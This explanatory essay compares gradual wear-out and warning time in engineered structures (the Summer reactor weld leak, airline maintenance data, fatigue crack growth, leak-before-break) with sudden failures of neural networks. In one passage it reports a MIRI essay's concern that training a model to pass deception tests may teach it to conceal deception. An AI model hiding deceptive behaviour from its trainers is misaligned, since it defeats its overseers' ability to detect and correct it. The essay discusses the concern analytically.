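# Gradual wear-out and sudden failure: engineered structures compared with neural networks

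## What does it mean for a failure to give warning?

Engineers keep bridges, aircraft and power stations safe partly by relying on damage being slow. Steel cracks and rubber wears, but the damage often takes months or years to become dangerous, which leaves time to find and repair it. Neural networks, the computer models behind most current AI, don't physically wear out. A network can give a wrong answer the first time it receives an unfamiliar input, and it can also keep working after someone removes a good part of its internal components. How much of the engineers' method applies to networks depends partly on what "gradual" means, because the word covers several properties that don't always occur together.

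### A leaking pipe and a mislabelled picture

On 7 October 2000, at the start of a refuelling shutdown, workers at the Virgil C. Summer nuclear power station in South Carolina found boric acid crystals on the floor of the reactor's containment building. There were more than 200 pounds of them, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Coolant System Weld Issues*. Coolant in this type of reactor contains dissolved boric acid, and leaking water had left the crystals behind. The water came from a crack 2½ inches long in the weld between a main coolant pipe and the reactor vessel. The commission's inspectors concluded in *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2001) that the leak had gone on for several months. Over the same operating cycle, the plant's periodic water balance had shown a coolant loss of 0.3 gallons a minute from unidentified sources. This was below the limit of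 1 gallon a minute, and nobody thought it unusual. The inspectors also accepted the company's assessment that the pipe had not been about to break.

An image classifier, a program that assigns labels to photographs, can fail quite differently. Suppose developers train one on pictures of cats, dogs and horses, and it labels such pictures correctly for a year. Then somebody gives it a picture of a fox, and it returns "dog" with 99 per cent confidence. An ordinary classifier could make this mistake. The program is in the same condition as the day before, and a test on cats the previous evening would have found nothing wrong.

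The leak was a precursor, meaning a measurable sign, such as a crack or a leak, that appears before an item loses its function. Warning time is the time between the first detectable precursor and the failure. It includes any period when nobody notices the precursor, which at Summer lasted months. Its length also depends on the instruments. Ultrasonic examinations of the pipe welds in 1987 and 1993 found no flaw that the engineering code would reject. In 2000, eddy current testing, which uses induced electric currents, detected small indications on the inside of the weld that ultrasound had missed, and laboratory analysis showed that several were shallow cracks.

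Whether something is a precursor or the failure itself depends on which function is being considered. Summer's operating rules allowed no leakage through the wall of the coolant system, so under those rules the pipe had already failed. The same leak is a warning to someone concerned about the pipe bursting.

Engineers also distinguish evident failures, which people notice during normal operation, from hidden failures, which they do not. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a personal essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates the difference with tyres. A driver soon notices a flat tyre on the road, but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. The refinery equivalent of the flat spare is a rarely used valve that has stuck open, which matters only when a furnace malfunctions and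 the fuel has to be shut off.

The fox is also a hidden failure, since a wrong label shown with 99 per cent confidence looks just like a right one. The engineer also worries that training an AI could turn an evident failure into a hidden one. Developers sometimes test a model by placing it in a simulated situation where deceiving its trainers would benefit it. If they then train the model to pass such tests, they may reward better concealment along with better behaviour. The essay gives no measurements to support this argument, but the mechanism matters for any scheme that depends on warning signs, because training can remove a sign and leave its cause in place.

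### Weights, training and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network is a long calculation. A photograph enters as a list of numbers that describe its pixels. The network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process with its own weights. Large networks have billions of weights. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so after a year of work they are identical to the originals. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If a picture of a fox scores 6 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse, "dog" receives about 403 parts out of 407, or 99 per cent. The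 percentages for the available labels always add up to 100, which leaves no share for "none of these" unless it is one of the labels.

Training sets the network's weights, which usually start as random numbers. The training program runs a labelled example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct label, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over many examples. The developers choose the examples and the measure of error, but they do not write the rule that separates a dog from a horse. Training directly corrects only errors on the examples it uses.

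Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A new camera, snow on the ground, or an animal absent from the training pictures can cause it. Inputs unlike those in the training data are called off-distribution. The change happens in the world, and the model's weights stay the same. Mechanical engineers similarly describe failure as the moment when the stress on an item exceeds its remaining resistance, which can happen because resistance has worn down or because stress has jumped. The fan blades of a jet engine can withstand thousands of hours of normal flight and still break when they hit one large bird. The fox example is closer to the bird strike than to the corroding weld, but the comparison is loose because engineers can state the load on a blade in agreed units and have no equally settled unit for how unusual a picture is.

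### Three questions inside the word "gradual"

Someone who calls a failure gradual may be answering any of these questions:

- Does the chance of failure rise with age?
- Does damage show in the individual item before it loses its function?
- Does performance fall in proportion to the damage or disturbance?

The question about age concerns the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next short interval, given survival so far. Suppose a hotel fits 100 new bulbs and ten of them burn out every month. The number of failures per month stays constant, but the hazard rate rises because fewer bulbs are left, from ten in 100 in the first month to ten in 90 in the second and ten in 50 in the sixth. The hazard rate at age t is f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the share of the original items failing per unit of time at that age and S(t) is the share still working. Wear-out means a hazard rate that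 rises with age or use because damage accumulates. It is the last part of the "bathtub curve", the textbook plot in which the hazard rate falls, levels off and then rises.

Filament bulbs wear out because tungsten evaporates from the hot wire and thins it, so an old bulb is more likely to fail on a given night than a new one. But a bulb gives close to its full light until the wire breaks, so a household has almost nothing to inspect. If a bulb matters, such as one over a fire exit, it is sensible to replace it at a set age, whatever it looks like.

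For a tyre's tread, the answers are all roughly yes. Tread wears with distance, a cheap gauge measures what remains, and grip on a wet road decreases as the grooves get shallower. But the same tyre can also pick up a nail, which is nearly as likely in its first month as in its third year. Many punctures leak slowly, so a pressure gauge may still give hours of notice. A puncture can therefore give warning even though ageing didn't cause it, unlike the bulb's failure, which comes from ageing but gives no warning. The answers depend on how the object fails, so the same tyre can need both a gauge and a spare.

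A computer program can fail without any kind of warning. For example, a program that averages a list of numbers by dividing their sum by how many there are can handle a list of a million numbers or a list of one, but it crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. The fault was there on the first day, and ten years of use do not enlarge it. Studying the program's past answers would not reveal it, though a careful reader of the code might find it, and there is no half-working state between a list of one and an empty list. A program's hazard rate can still jump with age. One that stores years as two digits becomes much more likely to fail on 1 January 2000, but this is not wear-out by the definition above, because no damage has accumulated.

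Graceful degradation is loss of performance roughly in proportion to the damage or disturbance. A neural network can be disturbed from outside, through its inputs, or damaged internally, and whether it degrades gracefully has to be assessed separately for each. Researchers study internal damage mainly through pruning and ablation. Pruning permanently removes weights, neurons (the units that each compute one weighted sum) or layers from a trained network. Ablation switches off or replaces one component's output to see what it contributes. Ablation sometimes triggers self-repair, a change in later components that makes up for part of the ablated component's effect without retraining.

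Tolerance of damage can hide the warning signs of failure. If five screws hold up a shelf that needs only three, two can fall out and the shelf won't sag until a third one does. Anyone who watches only the output of a damage-tolerant system can therefore miss the loss of its reserves.

### What warning time does for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are well established in the British nuclear industry, where the site licence requires the operator to produce one. In its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes a trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence. ONR adds that the document alone does not make an installation safe, because the operator must also do what it requires.

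Warning time changes what the owner of a coolant pipe has to argue. Without it, the owner must argue that no dangerous crack will ever form. The leak at Summer shows how hard that is to support. Inspectors found from the 1978 construction records that the weld had met the code, and the X-ray films showed no manufacturing flaw that could explain the leak. Repairs during construction had left the metal under tension, and it cracked from the inside. A committee member told an NRC meeting that piping of this kind had been very reliable, with very little evidence of cracking. If the warning time is known, the owner can accept that cracks may form and argue that people will find each one in time. An argument of this type, called leak-before-break, had already been approved for piping like Summer's. In it, a crack leaks a detectable amount of coolant well before the pipe could rupture.

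Let W be the shortest credible warning time, T the interval between inspections and R the time needed to respond. A precursor that appears just after one inspection goes unseen for almost all of T, so the operator needs T + R < W. If a crack is detectable for at least twelve months before rupture and a repair takes one month, inspecting every six months leaves five months to spare, provided that no inspection misses a detectable crack.

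Where an operator claims that monitoring will give forewarning, ONR asks for evidence on every term of that sum. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) call for a detailed assessment showing that the method and frequency of monitoring and the planned response suit how the item degrades, how fast it is expected to degrade, and the time from detection to an unsafe state. They also ask that failure modes in metal components be "gradual and predictable". For the civil structures that matter most to safety, they ask for failure that is gradual, ductile and, where loads develop slowly, detectable. Gradual and detectable are separate requirements here, as the light bulb example suggests they should be.

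Each term in T + R < W can go wrong, and the margin is only as reliable as the account of the damage behind it. At Summer, people looked at the leak rate, which was a precursor, but it fell within the range they thought normal. The company then planned a daily water balance and a control-room alarm for a leak of 0.75 gallons a minute, according to the NRC's *Information Notice 2000-17, Supplement 2*. That alarm would not have sounded at 0.3 gallons a minute, so to catch a similar leak the plant would still depend on the balance, a planned programme of gas sampling and closer inspections for boric acid. W can also shrink. In October 2006 inspectors at the Wolf Creek plant found five crack indications in three welds, several of them in the same weld. Cracks that start separately can join up, and the NRC warned that this could significantly reduce the time to a leak or a rupture.

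For the fox, W is zero, so no inspection interval is short enough to satisfy the inequality unless someone finds a different precursor, such as a measurable drift in the incoming pictures before the first serious error. A safety case is still possible. ONR recognises that some non-metallic materials may fail with little forewarning, and for less ductile structures it accepts a demonstration that failure is extremely unlikely under any credible event. It also allows a less demanding case for a component's integrity where other features would limit the harm if it failed. The equivalents for the classifier would be evidence that foxes almost never turn up, or a person who checks each label before anything depends on it. The evidence about rarity may be harder to get. The engineer in the MIRI essay points out that assessors of industrial plant usually have years or decades of failure data and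 detailed causal models to estimate from, whereas AI developers have benchmarks.

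## How much equipment actually wears out?

The bathtub curve starts high because some new items have manufacturing faults or were installed badly. Engineers call this period infant mortality. The failure rate then stays low and fairly level until it rises as items wear out.

Each stretch needs a different policy. Manufacturers can deal with infant mortality by burn-in, running new items on a test bench until the weak ones have failed. On the level stretch, replacing items at a set age doesn't help, because a new item is at least as likely to fail next month as the old one, and more likely if new items have a period of infant mortality. Replacement or overhaul makes sense just before the failure rate climbs, if enough items survive to that age to justify the cost.

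Engineers often describe these stretches with a formula named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull:

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1)

Here h(t) is the hazard rate at age t, λ sets the timescale (63 per cent of items have failed by age λ) and k sets the shape. Doubling the age multiplies the hazard by 2^(k−1). For k = 0.5 that factor is 0.71, so the hazard falls with age. For k = 1 it is 1, so the hazard stays constant, and for k = 3 it is 4, so the hazard rises.

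A single Weibull distribution can't produce a whole bathtub curve, because its hazard only falls, stays level or rises. But when an item has several independent causes of failure, their hazards add up. Suppose a one-year-old pump has a hazard of 4 per cent a year from faulty assembly (k = 0.5), 2 per cent from accidents (k = 1) and 0.1 per cent from metal fatigue (k = 3). The total is 6.1 per cent at one year and falls to 5.2 per cent at two. By eight years it has risen to 9.8 per cent, because the hazard from fatigue has grown from 0.4 per cent at two years to 6.4 per cent.

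### What United Airlines found

Airlines used to assume that the hazard rate of complex equipment eventually climbs with age, so they overhauled it at fixed ages. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, reported that this climb rarely appears. Both men worked for United Airlines, and the US Department of Defense sponsored the book. As United lengthened the intervals between overhauls, its analysts had plotted hazard curves for many components to check that reliability was not suffering.

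The book shows the method on a jet engine, the Pratt & Whitney JT8D-7, using three months of records from 1974. The analysts divided the engine's age since its last shop visit into 200-hour intervals. They counted each engine's passage through an interval as one trial, or as half a trial if the engine covered only part of the interval for any reason except failure. Between 0 and 200 hours there were 4 failures in 43.5 trials, or 9 per cent. The rate was 3 per cent between 400 and 600 hours and 25 per cent between 1,800 and 2,000 hours, but the 25 per cent came from 3 failures in 12 trials. Because rates based on so few trials vary widely, the analysts plotted total failures against total running hours, drew a smooth line through the points by hand and read the hazard from its slope. The hazard fell from 5.0 per cent per 100 hours just after a shop visit to 3.6 per cent at 600 hours, then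 rose to 4.9 per cent at 1,600. Nowlan and Heap noted that no standard distribution, including Weibull's, fitted their turbine engines satisfactorily.

The components that United studied fell into six patterns:

- bathtub curve: 4 per cent of items
- level or slowly rising hazard, then pronounced wear-out: 2 per cent
- gradual rise with no identifiable wear-out age: 5 per cent
- low hazard when new, then a quick rise to a constant level: 7 per cent
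- constant hazard at all ages: 14 per cent
- infant mortality, then a constant or very slowly rising hazard: 68 per cent

Nowlan and Heap concluded that the 89 per cent of items without a wear-out zone could not benefit from an age limit. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) gives the breakdown of that figure as 7, 14 and 68 per cent, and lists United's results alongside those of two later studies.

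Their explanation was complexity. A tyre or a brake pad has one or a few ways of failing, and failures of each type cluster around an average age. An engine has many ways of failing, each with its own average age, so the ages at failure spread out. Of 50 newly installed JT8D-7 engines, 21 failed before 2,000 hours. These failed at an average age of 861 hours, but the failures did not cluster around that age.

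Even when equipment becomes more likely to fail with age, overhauling it at a fixed age can add more shop visits than it prevents. Nowlan and Heap calculated that overhauling the JT8D-7 engine every 2,000 hours would prevent about 136 failures per million hours of operation but send 302 working engines to the shop, a net increase of 166 shop visits.

### Ships, submarines and the missing structures

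A Swedish study by Broberg in 1973 also covered aircraft equipment, and the US Navy analysed components from its surface ships in 1982. SUBMEPP, the navy's submarine maintenance planning office, later analysed 52 types of component. Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* reprints the 2001 paper by Tim Allen, a SUBMEPP analyst.

| Share of component types | United Airlines, 1968 | Broberg, 1973 | Navy surface ships, 1982 | Navy submarines, 2001 |
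|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronounced wear-out | 6% | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Gradual rise | 5% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| No wear-out | 89% | 92% | 77% | 71% |
| Infant mortality (overlaps with the rows above) | 72% | 69% | 32% | 8% |

Wear-out is therefore the minority pattern in all four samples, but it is much more common at sea. Allen attributed this partly to corrosion. The difference in infant mortality may be largely due to record-keeping. The navy runs its equipment in before a vessel enters service, and the submarine database starts only after the trial period, so early failures are not counted. In a later article for Reliabilityweb, *RCM, the Navy Way for Optimal Submarine Operations*, Allen adds an explanation from Jack Nicholas, who introduced these maintenance methods to the navy's ship engineers in the 1970s. Nicholas believed that detailed overhaul procedures had prevented some of the early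 failures on submarines.

These samples are a poor guide to structures such as bridges, even though wear-out was rare in them. The components that Allen lists include pumps, valves, circuit breakers and torpedo tubes, but no hull plating or frames. United's curves describe components that mechanics can remove and repair in a shop, not the airframe itself. Nowlan and Heap classed all parts of an aircraft's structure as items that wear out, because metal fatigue depends on total operating age and corrosion depends on the time since the last repair and protective treatment. The design goal for the Douglas DC-10 was an average of 120,000 flying hours before the first fatigue crack, with no fatigue problems expected on any individual aircraft before 60,000 hours.

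Dangerous failures are also scarce in the data. James Dolby explained in the book's bibliographic essay that operators can't let critical failures happen often enough to support a statistical analysis. The percentages therefore come mostly from equipment that operators could allow to fail repeatedly.

### Blended curves and missing old age

A hazard rate can fall even when no individual item improves with age. Suppose a tenth of a batch of pumps are defective and have a constant 50 per cent chance of failing each month, while the others have a constant 1 per cent chance. In the first month 5.9 per cent of the batch fail. In the second month 3.6 per cent of the survivors fail, and in the third 2.4 per cent. The rate falls because defective pumps tend to fail early and so make up a smaller share of the survivors each month.

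Wear-out can also be hard to see when a machine's parts wear out at different ages, because the failure rate of the whole machine may rise only gently. Allen found just one bathtub curve among his 52 component types, for an electromechanical device with numerous valves. Its early failures were mostly electrical and its late ones mostly in the valves, so the curve combined two separate problems. The combined curve is still the right one for deciding whether to overhaul the whole machine, but Allen recommended also examining each failure mode separately, since replacing one part may be enough.

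The percentages depend on which repairs are counted as resetting an item's age to zero. Reliabilityweb gives the example of a submarine's desurger, which uses a rubber bladder to damp pressure surges. When the analysts counted some unscheduled repairs as a fresh start, its failure rate rose sharply at 133 months. When they counted only scheduled overhauls, the rate rose steadily. Most of the submarine analyses counted only scheduled overhauls, so the 12 per cent figure may understate sudden wear-out. Deciding whether a slight rise counts as gradual wear-out also takes judgement. Allen ignored any slope so slight that the failure rate would take 33 years to go from 10 to 20 per cent a year.

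A more serious objection is that replacing equipment early prevents anyone from seeing whether it would have worn out. If a navy replaces every valve at five years, nobody learns how an eight-year-old valve behaves. Counting items removed early as half-trials adjusts for their removal, at least if they weren't removed because of their condition, but it can't show what happens at ages no item reached.

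The best reply to this objection is that operators did extend the limits and checked what happened. In 1959 United's inspectors dismantled R-2800 piston engines that had reached their overhaul limit and judged many parts too worn to last until a proposed later limit. United extended the limit anyway, eventually to 3,300 hours, and the failure statistics contradicted the inspectors' judgment. According to Reliabilityweb, most of the submarine components with no wear-out pattern had also once had overhaul intervals half as long. This evidence answers the objection only up to the ages the equipment reached. Allen accepted that, and called the money saved by cancelling overhauls a "cost avoidance" because the failure rate might still rise later.

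NASA's chart gives shares of equipment, although NASA describes 77 to 92 per cent of all failures in the three older studies as random. A type of tyre that fails a thousand times and a gauge that fails once would each count as one item. An operator therefore can't use the figures to predict what share of next year's breakdowns will come from ageing.

### From age limits to warning signs

In 1961 a joint group from the Federal Aviation Agency and the airlines concluded that "reliability and overhaul time control are not necessarily directly associated topics". Over the next few years United found that full overhauls could do harm. Units in which its shops corrected only the fault and known points of wear failed less often early on than fully overhauled ones, and were otherwise about as reliable. By 1972 the airline had stopped routinely stripping down its turbine engines and the complex components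 in its reliability programme.

Much of the maintenance work became inspection for signs of approaching failure. Nowlan and Heap called these inspections on-condition tasks, because an item stays in service on condition that it shows no defined sign of this kind. In one jet engine, bolts that held an air seal were breaking inside the turbine. A mechanic would turn the fan slowly by hand, listen at the tailcone for loose bolts, and estimate their number from the rattles. The engine could keep flying with three or fewer, but if there were four or more, someone had to look inside with a borescope, an optical probe, within 75 hours. An on-condition task works only if the sign can be detected and the time between the sign and failure is reasonably consistent. For a crack, that time depends on how fast it grows.

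Looking for precursors doesn't help when an item has already failed unnoticed, like the flat spare tyre. For hidden failures, Nowlan and Heap prescribed failure-finding tests, in which mechanics or crew operate the item at intervals to see whether it works. They gave the example of a device with a failure rate of 0.5 per 1,000 hours and a test every 500 hours. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance that the device works falls from 1 just after a successful test to e^(−0.25), or 0.78, just before the next, and averages about 0.89. The device would therefore not work in roughly one emergency out of nine. To raise the average to 95 per cent, which Nowlan and Heap described as a common target where safety is not at stake, the operator would have to test about every 210 hours. Crews test an engine's fire-warning system, which does affect safety, before every flight.

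Some other failures, like slow punctures, give warning even though age does not cause them. The navy used to replace the hydraulic cylinders in Trident submarines' torpedo tubes every 160 months. For the cylinders that work the tubes' slide valves, Allen found no link between age and failure, and the fitted line sloped slightly downwards. Most of the recorded faults were leaks of hydraulic fluid, and only one had stopped a cylinder from doing its job. Regular checks of pressure and operating time could detect the deterioration early enough for a repair, so the engineer responsible cancelled the scheduled replacements, avoiding an estimated $2.3 million in costs. A leak can start at any age and then worsen slowly, which would explain why the failures showed no link to age but still gave warning.

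The explosive cartridges in ejection seats are more like the light bulb, with a limited shelf life but no visible sign that one is about to fail. Manufacturers usually set the discard age for such items by testing for average life and dividing it by a safety factor, sometimes as large as three or four.

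## How do engineers turn slow crack growth into warning time?

A fatigue crack in metal grows a little each time the load rises and falls. Every flight bends an aircraft's wings and pressurises its cabin, which can lengthen a crack. Most of the components United studied had no wear-out age, but an airframe accumulates this damage throughout its life. Airlines can keep flying the aircraft because engineers can estimate how long a crack takes to become dangerous, and inspectors can look for cracks before then.

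### How fast a crack grows

The usual starting point is the Paris law, named after the American engineer Paul Paris:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of times the load has risen and fallen, and da/dN is the growth per load cycle. The stress intensity factor K describes how severe the stress is near the crack tip, and ΔK is the difference between its highest and lowest values in one cycle. Engineers find C and m by growing cracks in test samples. Both depend on the metal and conditions such as temperature.

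A longer crack concentrates more stress at its tip. For a simple crack, ΔK = YΔσ√(πa), where Δσ is the range of stress in each cycle and Y depends on the shape of the part and the position of the crack. If m = 4, raising √a to the fourth power gives a². With constant loads and a constant Y, the law becomes

da/dN = ka²

where k combines all the constants. Suppose that k is 0.00001 per millimetre per flight, that inspectors can detect a crack 2 mm long, and that the part breaks when the crack reaches a critical length of 20 mm. Integrating between those two lengths gives the number of flights:

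N = (1/k)(1/2 − 1/20) = 100,000 × 0.45 = 45,000

The crack stays short for most of that time. Halfway through, after 22,500 flights, it is only 3.6 mm long. It reaches 10 mm after 40,000 flights and grows the last 10 mm in 5,000. A straight-line projection from the first 1.6 mm of growth would give the part another 225,000 flights, ten times the true figure. Engineers therefore need the growth law as well as past measurements to set a schedule.

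In this example, detecting smaller cracks adds far more warning time than making the part tougher. Finding cracks at 1 mm would raise the warning time from 45,000 flights to 95,000, while making the part tough enough to survive a 40 mm crack would raise it only to 47,500.

The Paris law is most accurate for the middle stage of a crack's growth. Very small cracks may grow irregularly or not at all, and a crack close to its critical length grows faster than the law predicts. Real loads also vary from flight to flight, so engineers have to add up growth over a realistic mix of gusts, turns and landings.

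### Two chances to find it

The US Air Force changed its rules in the early 1970s because of several aircraft failures in which fatigue cracks grew from manufacturing flaws, according to the National Academies Press' *Engineering and Management Tasks*. Under the new approach, called damage tolerance, engineers assume that every important part already contains a flaw in the worst place and orientation. They then have to show that inspectors will find the flaw before the part fails.

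The U.S. Air Force's standard for aircraft structures, *MIL-STD-1530C* (2005), limits the interval between repeat inspections to at most half the time a flaw takes to grow from the smallest detectable size to the critical size. The 2016 edition keeps this rule. In the example, inspectors would have to return at least every 22,500 flights.

For the first inspection, engineers instead start from the largest flaw that could plausibly have left the factory. If that were 1 mm, the crack would take 95,000 flights to become critical, and the first inspection would be due by 47,500. After an inspection that finds nothing, engineers following the U.S. Air Force's *Damage Tolerance Inspection Methodology for Slow Crack Growth Metallic Structure* (2012) assume that a flaw just below the detectable size remains. They then restart the calculation at 2 mm, so later intervals are usually shorter than the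 first.

Halving the life to set the inspection interval gives inspectors two chances to find a crack. A crack that reaches 2 mm just after one inspection will be about 3.6 mm long at the next. If they miss it then, they get another chance just before it reaches 20 mm. That second chance comes very late if the operator uses the whole permitted interval, so the rule's wording, "at or before", matters because it allows earlier inspections.

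The factor of two also has to cover errors in the growth estimate, and a fairly small error in the assumed stress can use it up. If the stresses are 20 per cent higher than the engineers assumed, the crack grows 1.2⁴, or 2.07, times as fast. It then reaches 20 mm in about 21,700 flights, less than the 22,500 between inspections, and can break the part before anyone inspects it. The Air Force partly deals with this by tracking how each aircraft flies and adjusting its inspection dates.

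Whether inspectors find the crack depends on its size, their equipment and how easily they can reach it. The U.S. Air Force's *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018) defines the detectable crack size for setting inspection intervals as the size that inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding, at 95 per cent statistical confidence. On an aluminium edge, that size is 0.080 inches (about 2 mm) for an eddy current probe shaped to fit the edge and 0.250 inches (6.4 mm) for an ordinary pencil-shaped probe. Using the pencil probe in the worked example would cut the warning time from 45,000 flights to about 10,700 and the longest permitted interval to about 5,400.

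Visual inspection would give no warning in this case. AFGROW's *In-Service Inspection Damage Assumptions*, a section of an Air Force design handbook, assumes that a visual inspection of an assembled aircraft may miss any crack with less than 2 inches (51 mm) showing, and the example part would break before its crack grew that long. The handbook also rejects X-rays for finding tight fatigue cracks because X-rays are not sensitive enough.

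The Air Force prefers designs in which large damage is easy to see, because people can look over an aircraft more often than they can take it apart. AFGROW's *Inspection Categories and Inspection Intervals* gives typical intervals of ten flights for damage visible on a walk around the aircraft and a quarter of the aircraft's design life for inspections at a depot. Engineers can therefore use a cruder but more frequent check for a part that can survive a long crack.

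If two inspections each have a 90 per cent chance of finding a crack, and the misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Using 90 per cent for both is slightly pessimistic, because the crack will usually be larger and easier to find the second time.

The assumption that inspections are independent is harder to justify. Suppose that one crack in 20 lies where the probe cannot sense it, and that inspectors find 95 per cent of the others on each attempt. Each inspection still finds about 90 per cent of all cracks. But two inspections miss 5.2 per cent, and ten still miss 5 per cent, because they never find the hidden ones. If the inspections were independent, ten would miss only one crack in ten billion.

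The Air Force bulletin of 2018 describes how repeated inspections could miss the same crack. Mechanics sometimes strengthen a bolt hole by pulling an oversized tool through it, which squeezes the surrounding metal and slows crack growth. A crack at such a hole can tunnel beneath the surface, where an eddy current probe on the side from which the tool emerged may not detect it until it has grown well away from the hole. A rotating probe inside the hole does not have this problem, so changing the method can help more than repeating the same test. The bulletin also requires an investigation whenever inspectors miss a crack of significant size.

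### Where inspection is not enough

Civil aviation uses the same approach. In its guidance *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, asks manufacturers to show that a damaged aircraft can carry reasonable loads until someone finds the damage. It recommends structures with several load paths, so that neighbouring parts can take over when one breaks, and crack stoppers, which slow or halt a growing crack. Damage can also happen suddenly, for example when fragments of a burst engine hit the wing. Nobody can inspect the aircraft in time, so the remaining structure has to be strong enough for it to finish the flight.

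Damage tolerance may be impractical for some parts, such as landing gear. Manufacturers can instead set a retirement age from life tests, as they do for ejection-seat cartridges. The guidance starts from a safety factor of three, which the manufacturer adjusts for differences between the test and real service.

Inspections also become inadequate when many small cracks develop together. A row of rivet holes under similar loads may crack at about the same age, and each crack may be too short for normal inspection to detect reliably. A single 2 mm crack might be harmless, but 2 mm cracks at every hole can link up and open the whole row. The critical length of each crack is then close to or below the detectable length, which leaves no useful warning time. Engineers call this widespread fatigue damage, and the FAA regards it as certain in any aircraft that flies long enough without intervention.

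The FAA therefore doesn't allow manufacturers to rely only on inspections for structures prone to this damage. Manufacturers must set a limit on the aircraft's total flights or hours, and show with full-scale fatigue tests that widespread damage is unlikely before then. The limit may depend on replacing or modifying parts during the aircraft's life. An aircraft type can enter service before its fatigue test finishes, but no aircraft may exceed half the flight cycles the test specimen has completed. If the test loads represent real flying, age-related problems then appear in the specimen before they appear in the fleet.

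### A leak as a continuous inspection

Where leak-before-break holds, plant staff can find a crack in a coolant pipe without waiting for a scheduled inspection. Staff and instruments can detect escaping water on any day the plant is running, whereas inspectors might examine the weld only once in several years. This reduces T, the time between inspections in the inequality T + R < W, to a day or less.

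Regulators originally required operators to prepare for a sudden, complete break in the largest coolant pipe, so operators installed massive restraints to stop a broken pipe from whipping about and shields against the jet of escaping water. NRC and industry research found that this hardware could make plants less safe overall by getting in the way of inspections, as Sallaberry, Kurth and colleagues (2021) recount in *Probabilistic Leak-Before-Break Evaluation*, a study of the main coolant pipes in one reactor design. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let operators remove the hardware if an approved analysis showed that a rupture was extremely improbable.

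The NRC's *Leak-Before-Break Evaluation Procedures* (2007), section 3.6.3 of its Standard Review Plan, describes an acceptable calculation:

1. Engineers establish the strength and toughness of the pipe and weld materials and the loads on the pipe as built. They look for the places with the worst combination of stress and material properties.
2. At each of these places they imagine a crack right through the wall. They make it long enough to leak, in normal operation, ten times the smallest amount that the plant's instruments can detect.
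3. They calculate the critical crack length under normal loads combined with the safe shutdown earthquake, the design earthquake after which the plant must still be able to shut down safely. This length must be at least twice that of the leaking crack.
4. They multiply the combined loads by 1.4 and show that the leaking crack would still be stable.

If the instruments can detect a leak of 1 gallon a minute, the imagined crack must leak 10 gallons a minute. If that crack is 150 mm long, the critical length must be at least 300 mm. The factor of ten allows for errors in predicting and measuring the leak, mistakes by staff, and particles that may plug the crack. The factor of two allows for errors in the crack lengths. Engineers can reduce the load factor from 1.4 to 1.0 if they add the loads without letting any cancel out, because that method already overstates the total.

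These margins show that a leaking crack is well short of the critical length, but not whether it would take a week or five years to get there. The NRC deals with this mainly by refusing to accept the argument for pipes exposed to damage that could bring a leaking crack to critical length quickly, or break the pipe before it leaks. Where the NRC does accept the argument, the operator may remove pipe restraints and jet shields, but must keep the containment building and emergency cooling system able to handle a large break.

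### Ways to break without leaking first

Before they accept the calculation, reviewers must rule out several causes of failure, including those in the table. Each could break the pipe before a leak gave people time to act.

| Cause | Why a timely leak might not occur |
|---|---|
| Water hammer | Moving water stops abruptly and sends a pressure surge through the pipe. The load can exceed the pipe's strength in a single event. |
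| Creep | Hot metal slowly stretches under a steady load. Damage can spread through a wide area of the wall, which then gives way together. |
| Erosion and corrosion | Flowing water can thin a large patch of wall until it bursts, without a small crack leaking first. |
| Brittle fracture | A crack too short to leak much can suddenly run through the metal. |
| Fatigue | Vibration at 20 cycles a second produces 1.7 million cycles a day, so a crack can grow from leaking to critical very quickly. Temperature swings can also start cracks at many points around the pipe. |
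| Stress corrosion | A crack can spread a long way around the inside before it penetrates the wall. Little sound metal may remain when the leak begins. |
| Indirect causes | A falling object or a failed support can break a pipe that has no crack. |

Each exclusion requires different evidence. For water hammer, the NRC accepts either records of how often it has occurred in similar piping and a review of operating procedures, or design changes that prevent it. Creep is less of a concern if the pipe stays below 700°F (371°C) for ferritic steel or 800°F (427°C) for austenitic steel, a type of stainless steel. Piping with a history of fatigue cracking does not qualify. The operator must also show that hot and cold water mix well enough to avoid repeated temperature swings, and that vibration will not cause cracks.

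Brittle fracture removes the warning that slow crack growth would otherwise give. During the Second World War, American shipyards built Liberty cargo ships quickly by welding the hull plates instead of riveting them. Some of the hulls fractured suddenly, and a few ships broke in two. Their steel could bend and stretch when warm but became brittle in the cold. Cracks often started at flaws in the welds or at the square corners of hatches, where stress was concentrated. Once a crack began to spread quickly, it could pass from plate to plate through the welds, whereas the gaps between riveted plates might have stopped it.

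The critical crack length explains why this happened without notice. A crack becomes unstable when K reaches the metal's fracture toughness, K_c. Rearranging the formula for K gives the critical length:

a_c = (1/π)(K_c/Yσ)²

Critical length is therefore proportional to the square of toughness. If cold halved the toughness of the part in the worked example, its critical length would fall from 20 mm to 5 mm, and inspectors would still have 30,000 flights of warning. If cold reduced the toughness to a quarter, the critical length would be 1.25 mm, which is below the 2 mm minimum that inspectors can detect, so they would have no warning even though the growth law had not changed.

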